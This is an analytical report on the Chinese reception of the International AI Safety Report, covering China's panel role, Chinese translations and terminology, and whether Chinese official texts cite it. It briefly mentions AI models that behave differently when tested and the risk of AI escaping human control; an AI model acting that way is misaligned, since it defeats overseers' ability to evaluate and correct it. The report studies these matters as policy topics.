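# How Chinese officials, state media and policy experts have received the International AI Safety Report

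## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what is China's part in it?

The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") is a recurring review of the scientific literature on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they may cause, and which methods reduce that harm. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, generating images and fixing computer code. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and the British government provides much of its staff. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, published in February 2026.

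China has been involved in the Report from the start. A Chinese vice-minister attended the November 2023 summit in Britain that launched it, China has a nominee on its advisory panel, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing advise its writers. This involvement does not establish what the Chinese government thinks of the Report, because a seat on the panel commits a government to very little. Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars also comment on AI with very different degrees of authority.

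### The commission from Bletchley Park

The UK convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and politicians in London disagreed over whether China should attend. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (Chatham House, 2023) described criticism of the invitation from within the governing party. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, urging him to reconsider.

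Sunak let the invitation stand, and Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), Wu shared a stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and called for collaboration against the unintended harms of "frontier" models, the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose systems. He also attended the government leaders' closed-door meetings on the second day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time.

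China was included in the summit's scientific work on AI but not in its discussion of testing. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China among 28 countries that, together with the European Union, resolved to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI risks. The Declaration does not mention a report. The next day Britain, as chair of the summit, issued *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which announced that the countries represented had agreed to support an independent review of frontier AI and that the UK had commissioned Bengio to chair it. China is on the list of countries at the end. On the same day, a smaller group of governments and companies discussed the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU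 as participants, without China.

The documents that record China's agreement to the Report are British. Sunak announced that every country had committed to nominate experts (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), and a minister told the UK Parliament that all the countries in attendance had welcomed the initiative. As host, Britain had reason to describe the other countries' agreement generously, and a chair's statement carries no signatures. China's later conduct supports these accounts only on the nomination of an expert, since a Chinese expert was on the panel by the time the interim report appeared in May 2024.

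### Who writes it, who decides and who pays

Sunak's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but no government approves the text of the Report. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each edition and comments on drafts. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still disagree may record their view in a footnote or an appendix.

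Just over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, to companies and civil society groups, and to senior advisers, who are established researchers chosen by the chair. The writers decide which comments to take up.

The Report makes no policy recommendations. Both the founding statement and the 2024 rules excluded them. The International Institute for Sustainable Development headlined its notice of the 2026 edition *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* because the experts favour layering several safeguards, but that is technical advice, not a call for a law. A ministry in Beijing can therefore cite the Report's findings on cyberattacks, for example, without accepting a licensing scheme or a treaty, and it can also ignore the Report with little consequence.

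The UK's science ministry provides "operational support" for the report, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. The secretariat, meaning the staff who run the process, sits partly in the UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until early 2025) and partly at Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. The British publication pages for the interim report and the January 2025 edition give no budget, so the total cost and any Canadian share of it are unclear. Each edition carries a Crown copyright notice, which means the British state owns the text, but an open licence lets others reuse it.

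The series has five publications so far. The right-hand column shows which people and firms from mainland Chinese organisations appear on the contributor pages.

| Publication | Date | Summit it preceded | Names from mainland Chinese organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | Zeng Yi (panel); Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (senior advisers); Kwan Yee Ng (writer) |
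| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | The same four; the company Zhipu.ai (reviewer) |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | none | Yao and Zhang |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | none | Yao and Zhang |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Yao, Zhang and Ng; China on the panel's list of countries |

Seventy-five experts worked on the interim report, titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and 96 worked on the January 2025 edition. The Key Updates are short reports on whatever has changed most since the last full edition. In the first, Bengio explained that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year. That update covered capabilities and the risks that follow from them, and the November update covered safeguards (both Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).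 The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

### The Chinese contributors, and who chose them

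China's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel is Zeng Yi (also written Yi Zeng), a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research academy. He is named on the panel lists of May 2024 and January 2025, and on the list of 4 July 2025 in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition lists the countries but doesn't name their nominees. In July 2025 the United States, Kenya, Switzerland and Türkiye were represented by officials from ministries or departments, while China, Brazil, Chile and India were represented by academics. Zeng works for a state body, but he does not speak for a ministry as a serving civil servant would.

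He is also the only Chinese contributor whom the Chinese government chose. Under the rules, the chair appoints the senior advisers and the writers, so Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua, took part because Bengio valued their standing and they were willing to help. Yao is a Turing Award winner and Zhang a former president of the search company Baidu. The same is true of Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance. Ng was a writer on the interim report and on both full editions, and in 2026 was the only one of 33 writers with an affiliation in China. The two Key Updates of 2025 had no writer from a Chinese organisation.

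China also has a few looser ties to the report. Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology helped to write the interim report and the January 2025 edition, and Pascale Fung of the same university was a senior adviser before she went to Meta. Bengio excluded companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but let them review the full edition. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer of large language models, among its reviewers. The 2026 industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the South Korean firms LG and Naver, but not Zhipu.ai. The acknowledgements do not explain its absence, which may have nothing to do with politics.

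### Nominating an expert and endorsing a text

The British press release of January 2025 called the Report "mandated by more than 30 countries including France, China and the United States". This is fair in that the governments at Bletchley agreed that there should be a report, but it does not mean that they endorse the findings. According to a disclaimer in the January 2025 edition, the text does not represent the views of any government that supported its development. The 2026 edition has slightly softer wording ("does not necessarily represent") and adds that the panel "provided technical feedback only".

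So China's nomination of Zeng is evidence that some part of the Chinese government thought it worthwhile for an expert to take part, but not that anyone in government has read or agrees with, for instance, the chapter on loss of control.

A panel member's silence also does not amount to assent. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes an appendix for dissenting views, and the only entries are from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, who found the tone excessively negative. The appendix does not show whether Zeng, who had the same option, agreed with the draft, had his objections met before publication, or preferred not to air them in print.

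Members do have one obligation in their home countries. According to the panel's page on the British government website, they "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". Some governments have helped. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), a page on an official site, summarises the Report and names Australia's panel member and the Australian groups that contributed. But the duty falls on the nominee, not the state, so a Chinese ministry that publishes nothing has not broken a commitment, and the natural place to look for the duty's fulfilment in China is Zeng's own talks and articles.

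### The United States leaves the list

Until late 2025 the panel covered 30 countries, the 29 on the founding statement's list and New Zealand, which joined later. Both Key Updates gave that number. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was the United States' member in January 2025, and Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, held the seat on the July 2025 list. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gave the number as 29 and omitted the United States from its printed list. China is on the earlier and the 2026 lists.

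When the new edition was published, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the administration objected to the content or was withdrawing from another international arrangement. Withdrawal would fit its general position. On 20 February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to the summit in New Delhi, said that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). But the Report does not govern anything, so his remark gives context for the decision but does not explain it.

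Since a government can take its name off the list shortly before publication, China may have chosen to stay on. But it is hard to tell, because staying requires no action, and China's name would remain whether its officials valued the Report or had never thought about it. Of the two countries that lead in AI, only China now has a nominee on the panel, which makes the Report harder to dismiss in Beijing as an American instrument.

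### Shared or Western-led

It remains possible to dismiss it as a British one, and the facts of its construction give some support to both descriptions.

Chinese readers who want to treat the Report as a shared international work can cite the founding agreement, which China joined, and the panel, whose members come from Nigeria, Indonesia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia as well as Europe. All members have the same right to comment and register dissent. The British government also wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that no government had influence over the content, and Bengio thanked it for granting the writers complete independence.

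There is just as much evidence for seeing the Report as a Western product. Britain commissioned it, chose the chair, supplied the rules and owns the text. The secretariat is in London and Montréal. Nearly all the writers work at institutions in Europe and North America, and two of the 24 senior advisers in 2026 were from China. A British minister contributed a foreword to the interim report and every full edition, alongside a minister from the country due to host or co-host the next summit (South Korea, then France, then India), but no Chinese minister has written one.

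In January 2025 the British government undertook to provide the Report's secretariat only "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and said one might emerge from discussions at the UN and among national AI safety institutes. A year later the Report had its own website instead of a page on the government's, but the UK AI Security Institute and Mila were still the secretariat for the 2026 edition. China's government prefers the UN as the venue for AI governance, so the location of the long-term home matters more to it than the nationality of the chair.

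### Whose words count as Beijing's

Foreign readers get Chinese comment on AI from people and outlets that differ widely in how close they are to the leadership, and can easily mistake a newspaper feature for government policy. In descending order of authority, these sources are the top leaders, the ministries, the Xinhua news agency and People's Daily, the state's foreign-language outlets, former officials and university institutes.

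Speeches by Xi Jinping or the premier, and documents issued in the name of the Communist Party's Central Committee or the State Council (the cabinet), set the official line for everyone below them. The Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China issued in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, has this rank, and Chinese diplomats have cited it since as the country's position. Praise for the Report in such a text would be nearly conclusive evidence of official approval. The absence of praise is much weaker evidence of disapproval, since heads of government seldom discuss any scientific review by name.

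Ministries speak for the government within their own fields. The foreign ministry comments on who should run international AI governance, the science ministry on research cooperation, and the Cyberspace Administration of China writes many of the rules for AI services. A friendly remark from one of them shows that the subject is acceptable and that part of the bureaucracy sees a use in it, but does not commit the others. Wu Zhaohui's call for collaboration at Bletchley is good evidence that the science ministry wanted to be part of the discussion of frontier risks in 2023. It cannot be evidence of what anybody thought of the Report, which had not yet been written.

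Xinhua is the state news agency, and People's Daily is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Their editors work under Party supervision, so their choice of stories and tone gives a fair idea of what the leadership is content for the Chinese public to read. People's Daily uses the pen name Zhong Sheng for commentaries on foreign affairs, and one of these carries far more weight than a news item that relays a press release. Other outlets reprint Xinhua's copy word for word, so a story that appears on thirty websites may be a single Xinhua report.

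China Daily, CGTN and the English edition of Global Times write for foreigners. They are the best source on how Beijing would like its AI policy to look from abroad, but they reveal little about what officials tell each other. China Daily's 14 February 2026 article on that year's edition covered the Report's material on China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. Recognition from an international body is useful to such a paper whether or not any ministry accepts the Report's findings on risk. Global Times commentary is also often sharper than the official line.

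Former officials, especially retired diplomats, can say things at a conference that a serving minister cannot. They know the internal debates and want to stay in good standing, so their remarks show which views are acceptable among people close to power. But they cannot commit the government to anything, and a sarcastic aside may reflect only personal irritation. Foreign journalists quote them often, partly because serving officials are hard to reach, so English-language coverage can overstate their importance in Chinese policy.

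Scholars and university institutes are the furthest from the leadership. Their writing is the most detailed and the most likely to engage with the Report's contents, and it shows what Chinese specialists think and what they judge safe to publish. It is weak evidence of the government's views, even where the institution has official ties, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences does. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is harder to place. This network of institutes appeared in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, so it has some claim to represent China abroad, though it is not a ministry. The best-known scholars, Zeng, Yao and Zhang, all worked on the Report, so their favourable views of it are not fully independent.

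## How did the Report reach readers in Chinese?

The Report is written in English, and its official Chinese texts are short. In Chinese, the British government issued executive summaries of the interim report and the January 2025 edition, and Bengio's office issued a press release for the 2026 edition. A search for full translations by Chinese institutes, publishers and Concordia AI found none available to download, and it found no Chinese version of the two Key Updates or of the 2026 edition itself. Some may still exist, since a ministry or university can translate a foreign document for its own staff without publishing it.

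### The two summaries from London

The British government's web page for the interim report also offers the summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Together with English, these are the six official languages of the United Nations, so the Chinese version is not evidence of a special effort to reach Beijing. The page's update history doesn't date the translations, but a code in the Chinese file's web address appears to show that it was uploaded on 13 June 2024, nearly four weeks after the English text came out.

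That summary, *先进人工智能安全国际科学报告* ("International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI"), looks like an office document, with "OFFICIAL", the British civil service's marking for routine business, at the top and bottom of every page. It lists no contributors, so Chinese readers do not learn from it that Bengio chaired the work or that Zeng, Yao and Zhang took part. One bullet point, on disinformation, breaks off partway through a sentence about watermarks, the hidden signals that help to identify AI-generated content. The full sentence appears in the Chinese summary of the next edition, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), *国际人工智能安全报告* ("International AI Safety Report"). It adds a warning missing from the 2024 version, that such measures are useful but people with modest technical skill can usually get around them.

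The next edition came out in English on 29 January 2025, Lunar New Year's Day, when most offices in China close for a week. According to the update history of the Report's British publication page, the government added the translations on 18 February, a week after the Paris summit ended. The web address of the Chinese PDF suggests a date of 24 February, so officials may have replaced the first file. Either date was too late for the Chinese delegation to use the translation in Paris.

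The Chinese file has 22 pages, while the English edition has 229 before its references. The Chinese file lists the contributors and includes a note by Bengio on what happened after the writers finished, the key findings and the executive summary. It omits the forewords by Bengio and by the French and British ministers, and all the chapters that set out the evidence. The only Chinese company it discusses is DeepSeek, whose R1 model Bengio mentions as a sign that researchers are reducing the cost of running advanced models.

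The Chinese version does not name a translator. Its acknowledgements thank Concordia AI, but so do those in Bengio's English edition, so this is not a translator's credit. Whoever translated it probably did not work at a Chinese AI institute. Zeng Yi and Kwan Yee Ng appear in characters, but Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang appear in Latin letters, although Chinese computer scientists know them as 姚期智 and 张亚勤. The British research programme Responsible AI UK has become "Responsible 人工智能UK", as if somebody had replaced "AI" with the Chinese term throughout. One sentence about new research on bias and loss of control appears twice in slightly different words, and a sentence in the conclusion has no main verb. A Chinese reader can follow the text without much trouble, but apparently no editor in the field checked it.

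Two of the translation mistakes matter more because they make the Report seem more official than it is. In English, the nominated panel is only part of the group of 96 experts, but in Chinese all 96 seem to come from that panel, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The disclaimer about governments' views also changes. The Chinese version covers only the views of "any government personnel" (任何政府人员), which leaves open whether the Report represents the views of their governments. Someone who read only the Chinese could conclude that Beijing had agreed to the findings.

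### The 2026 press release and the English copies

Bengio's office announced the 2026 edition in Chinese through a commercial newswire. The Hong Kong outlet am730 carried the release, which is dated 4 February (PR Newswire, 2026). It is in traditional characters, which are used in Hong Kong and Taiwan, while the mainland uses simplified ones. It is unclear whether a simplified version also went out. The English original, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), is dated 3 February.

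The Chinese release summarises the findings in six points, on subjects such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and models that behave differently when tested. It quotes Bengio and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says that the British government commissioned the Report. It does not mention China. Its closing paragraph describes the Expert Advisory Panel as "endorsing" the Report (背書), whereas the English release opens with the looser phrase "backed by". Because China has a seat on the panel, the stronger Chinese word could wrongly suggest that Beijing approved the Report.

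Mainland readers can also find the English text under Chinese titles. Fxbaogao (发现报告), a Chinese document-sharing site, lists the interim report as Bengio (2024), *2024先进人工智能安全性评估国际科学报告中期报告*, dated 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. It lists the first Key Update as *国际人工智能安全报告*, with a subtitle meaning "first key update", and the 2026 edition as Clare and Prunkl (2026), *2026年国际人工智能安全报告*. The site gives the source of the Key Update as an "unknown institution", but it names the British government (英国政府) as the source of the other two, so people who find the Report there will probably take it for a British government paper.

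### Chinese titles and terms

The three official Chinese texts differ in their vocabulary, which suggests that each was a fresh piece of work by a different translator.

| English | Interim summary (2024) | Summary of the 2025 edition | Press release (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the Report | 先进人工智能安全国际科学报告 | 国际人工智能安全报告, with the 2024 title as subtitle | 國際人工智能安全報告 |
| General-purpose AI | 通用人工智能 | mostly 通用型人工智能 | 通用人工智能 |
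| Safety | 安全 | 安全 | 安全 |
| Security | 安全, in the word for cybersecurity | 安全 in cybersecurity; 安保 where "safety" stands beside it | 安全, in the name of the UK AI Security Institute |
| Loss of control | 失控 | 失控 | not mentioned |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 专家咨询委员会 | 专家顾问小组 | 專家諮詢委員會 |

The Report has several Chinese titles, so a search of Chinese sources for one will miss the others. Fxbaogao's copy of the interim report uses a third title, which means roughly "International Scientific Report on the Evaluation of the Safety of Advanced AI".

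The term for general-purpose AI causes the most confusion. The interim summary uses 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. Readers who take the term in its usual sense would understand the summary to mean that AGI already holds conversations and writes short computer programs. The summary defines the term as AI that can perform many kinds of task, but a reader who misses the definition may think the Report is about a technology that does not yet exist. The translator of the 2025 summary added a character, 型 ("type"), to mark the difference, but left it out in two places. The 2026 press release uses the AGI term again. A Chinese commentator who writes that the Report is about AGI may therefore have got this from the official translation.

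"Loss of control" is easier to translate. 失控 (*shikong*) is the everyday word for a car skidding or a crowd getting out of hand, and the 2025 summary accurately defines it as AI systems escaping anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The idea was also familiar in Chinese policy. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), China's cybersecurity standards committee had already proposed standards on loss of control in a plan published in January 2025.

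### What *anquan* does to the title

English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies, and in AI policy the choice of word can be political. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a focus on crime and national security. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both meanings. The institute's name is 人工智能安全研究所 in both the 2025 summary and the 2026 press release, so a reader who follows the Report only in Chinese would not know that the name had changed.

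Chinese can mark the difference between "safety" and "security", but the result is awkward. In his note to the 2025 edition, Bengio discussed o3, an OpenAI model whose test results appeared after the writers had finished. He called "generating evidence on the safety and security implications of the trends implied by o3" an urgent priority for research. The Chinese summary translates the quoted words as 就o3所预示的发展趋势对安全和安保的影响收集证据, or "collecting evidence on how the development trends that o3 foreshadows affect *anquan* and *anbao*". The translator had already used *anquan* for "safety" and needed a second word for "security". The translation is otherwise accurate, but *anbao* (安保) refers to guards, the policing of events and the protection of buildings, whereas Bengio presumably had hackers and weapons in mind.

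The Chinese title, 国际人工智能安全报告, could equally mean "International AI Security Report", because *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. Chinese readers also know the phrase 人工智能安全 from domestic policy, where it has a broad meaning. On 28 February 2025, ten days after the British translations went online, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on public security. Concordia AI reports that the session placed AI risks alongside disaster prevention, food and drug safety and cybersecurity, all of which Chinese describes as *anquan*. Concordia AI also describes an essay from a think tank close to China's security authorities that counted slower development than other countries among the AI risks to national security. The Report's summary includes no comparable risk.

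Chinese institutes use *anquan* in the same way in their own reports. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* in 2026. Its foreword groups AI *anquan* with cybersecurity and data security and describes it as the newest and most complex of the three. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, used both words, "Safety/Security", in the English title.

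The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". This causes little confusion in the body of the Report, because the summaries explain which risks they cover, and several of these, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, are matters of security in English too. But the ambiguity makes the Report's influence harder to trace. 人工智能安全 is an ordinary phrase in China, so when an official uses it, only the full title or Bengio's name shows that the official means the Report. English versions of Chinese documents can also mislead, since translating 安全 as "safety" rather than "security" makes a cybersecurity policy look closer to the Report.

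### Who asked for a translation

The British government supplied a Chinese version of the summary, as it did Arabic and Russian ones, so that more people could read it. This does not show whether anyone in Beijing had asked for it. A Chinese institution that translates a text itself has decided that its readers need it and has spent time or money on the work.

Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management translated the whole of a shorter work by some of the same people. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024, three days after the interim report. The School introduced its translation with the Chinese names and Tsinghua titles of three of the paper's authors, Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan. The paper covers much of the same ground as the Report, including loss of human control, and the Report's open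 licence allows anyone to translate it, so neither subject nor copyright was the obstacle to translating the Report. Length and pride may explain the difference. The paper is a few pages long and had a Tsinghua professor among its lead authors, while the Report is many times longer and Yao and Zhang were only advisers on it.

Other signs of Chinese interest are weaker, though they do come from inside China. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, invited Bengio to present the interim report's findings at its forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, which is less surprising given that Ng works for Concordia AI. Somebody also uploaded copies of the English text to Fxbaogao. Chinese institutes have published commentaries on the Report, such as *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) from Fudan University, but these are not translations.

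In Paris, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, mentioned a Chinese translation of around 400 pages, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. It is far too long to be the British summary, which was not yet online. If a Chinese ministry or university commissioned the translation, it would be the best evidence of demand, stronger than everything the British government has posted. But the BBC does not report who made it, and an assistant could have produced it in an afternoon with translation software.

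## Have Chinese ministries and leaders cited or endorsed the Report?

Six official texts on AI that China has issued or hosted since the May 2024 interim report do not mention the Report. They include the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Two searches for ministry documents under the Report's current Chinese title, 国际人工智能安全报告, also found nothing. A mention could still exist, because those searches did not cover the Report's other Chinese titles and some of the documents most likely to cite it remain unchecked.

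The six texts' omission of the Report is weaker evidence of the government's view of it than it seems, because none of them cites any scientific review of AI. Xi's speech also omits the UN Scientific Panel, which China supports. The closest the Chinese government has come to endorsing the Report was joining the Bletchley Declaration, before the Report was written.

### The texts and what they cite

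In November 2025, China contributed its main statements on AI to a discussion of "Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI" at the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The Government of China's *Contribution by China* (2025) consists of four earlier documents in Chinese and English: the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The Initiative predates the Report, and the other three came out after the interim report.

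The other three of the six texts date from July 2026, when Shanghai hosted the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026) is Xi's opening address. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) is the conference's closing statement, published in English by the Chinese news site Jiemian. *MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026) is the Chinese foreign ministry's bilingual transcript of a press conference held the day Xi spoke, where a spokesman took questions about the speech.

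The table lists these texts alongside others that could naturally mention the Report. "Not checked" means that the full official text may or may not mention the Report. The table omits the February 2025 Paris summit, where Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing spoke for China, because the summit needs a separate account.

| Date | Issuer and text | Mention of the Report | What the text cites or promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
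| 1 November 2023 | Chinese delegation at Bletchley, in Xinhua's summary | No; the Report did not exist yet | Global AI Governance Initiative |
| May 2024 | Statements around the Seoul summit | Not checked | Not checked |
| 4 July 2024 | World AI Conference: Shanghai Declaration | No | The UN as "main channel" |
| 9 September 2024 | Cybersecurity standards committee: AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Not checked | Global AI Governance Initiative |
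| 27 September 2024 | Chinese government: AI Capacity-Building Action Plan | No | A UN General Assembly resolution on AI; the UN's 2030 Agenda |
| 26 July 2025 | World AI Conference: Global AI Governance Action Plan | No | UN Global Digital Compact; UN Scientific Panel; international standards bodies |
| 15 September 2025 | Cybersecurity standards committee and national computer emergency centre: Framework 2.0 | Not checked | Global AI Governance Initiative |
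| 17 November 2025 | Chinese government: submission to the UN science commission | No | Its own four earlier documents |
| 27 November 2025 | State Council Information Office: arms control white paper | Not checked | A workshop with the chemical weapons treaty body |
| February 2026 | Statements at the New Delhi summit | Not checked | Not checked |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping: speech at the World AI Conference | No | The UN's role; five Chinese initiatives |
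| 17 July 2026 | Foreign ministry: regular briefing | No | Global AI Governance Initiative; UN agreements |
| July 2026 | World AI Conference: chair's statement | No | UN Scientific Panel; UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| September 2026 | US-China AI dialogue | Not checked | Not checked |
| September and October 2026 | Foreign ministry briefings | Not checked | Not checked |

### From Bletchley to the Action Plan

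Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui could not have cited the Report at Bletchley, since Britain had not yet announced it. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), his delegation presented the Global AI Governance Initiative and asked for developing countries to have a larger say. It also offered to help form an international mechanism "with universal participation". The Report has never had universal participation, since most of the world's governments have no nominee on its panel.

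Chinese officials had their first real opportunity to cite the Report in July 2024, seven weeks after the interim version came out. Bengio presented the interim findings at a forum during that year's World AI Conference, which also issued the Shanghai Declaration. One of the Declaration's five parts is about safety and covers data protection, cybersecurity, terrorism and testing according to risk. The Declaration does not mention loss of control, the most contested subject in the interim report, or refer to scientific evidence about what AI systems can do. Different people were responsible for the forum and the Declaration, and the Declaration's drafters may never have heard Bengio's talk.

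The Capacity-Building Action Plan followed in September 2024. It is mostly about help for poorer countries (laboratories, training courses, data), but one passage calls on countries to assess the risks of AI research and applications jointly. The Report is roughly this kind of joint assessment, but the plan asks for assessment frameworks "under the framework of the U.N." that take account of developing countries' interests.

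The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is the most telling of the three. It does not mention the Report, although two editions had been published by then, with a Chinese nominee on the Report's panel. The eleventh of the plan's 13 points supports "the establishment and early operation" of the UN Scientific Panel, which did not yet exist. That point lists UN commitments under the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, so the Report would have been out of place there. It would have fit best in the tenth point, which calls for timely risk assessment, a testing and evaluation system, and the sharing of information about threats, but that point cites no sources.

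It was unclear at first how far the Action Plan spoke for the government. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that the plan was issued under the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no ministry had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out. The submission to the UN commission four months later partly resolved this, since Beijing sent the plan to Geneva as China's own contribution. The commission, which deals with science, had asked about AI, and the government replied with four policy statements and no new text. The officials who assembled the submission gave no sign that they considered the Report part of China's work on AI.

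### The Safety Governance Framework and the white paper

The AI Safety Governance Framework is more technical than the diplomatic texts, so its drafters had more reason to consult a scientific review. The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 1.0 in September 2024. The introduction to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) states that its purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre, which both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, released version 2.0 a year later.

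Sheehan and Singer (2025) studied version 2.0 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They found the same reference to the Initiative. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 list technical institutes close to the government, research laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer also report that version 2.0 has more on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and jobs. Its proposed remedies for loss of control include a "circuit breaker" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

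Several of these subjects are also in the Report's January 2025 edition, which came out between the two versions, but the overlap has explanations other than influence. Sheehan and Singer attribute the changes to a year of technical progress, especially the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models. TC260 also put loss of control into its own standards plan in the same month the Report appeared. Sheehan and Singer judge that the Framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and developers, partly because the authorities released it during the national cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. A citation of the Report in such a document would mean more than a diplomat's compliment, because it would show that Chinese specialists had found the Report useful.

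The arms control white paper of 27 November 2025 has higher standing than the Framework because it came from the State Council Information Office, the cabinet's publishing arm. Concordia AI summarised it in *AI Safety in China #24*. The white paper warns that the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, is a growing danger, citing a workshop that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues do not discuss risks from AI.

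That pattern would be odd if the drafters had worked from the Report, which covers biological weapons and cyberattacks at length. Concordia AI suggests that they may have wanted to draw attention to China's part in the workshop, and notes that Chinese government bodies have discussed AI risks in biology and nuclear weapons elsewhere. This seems right, and officials' preference for an event that China had helped to run probably determined which risk they wrote about.

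### Xi Jinping and the foreign ministry in July 2026

Xi's speech in Shanghai is the most authoritative Chinese text on AI since the Global AI Governance Initiative, and also the closest in substance to the Report. Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", warned of "inherent and secondary risks", and called for early-warning and emergency systems. Near the end, he said that governments must keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". He used the word 失控, which the British government's Chinese summaries also use for this risk.

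In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments published by a Stanford project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised the danger for future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. Arcesati doubted that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the phrase, a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before had taken a broader view of human control that included keeping human judgment and power in an age of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought the leadership was taking safety more seriously because Chinese models were approaching the frontier and Beijing wanted credibility abroad. None of the contributors traced Xi's language to the Report.

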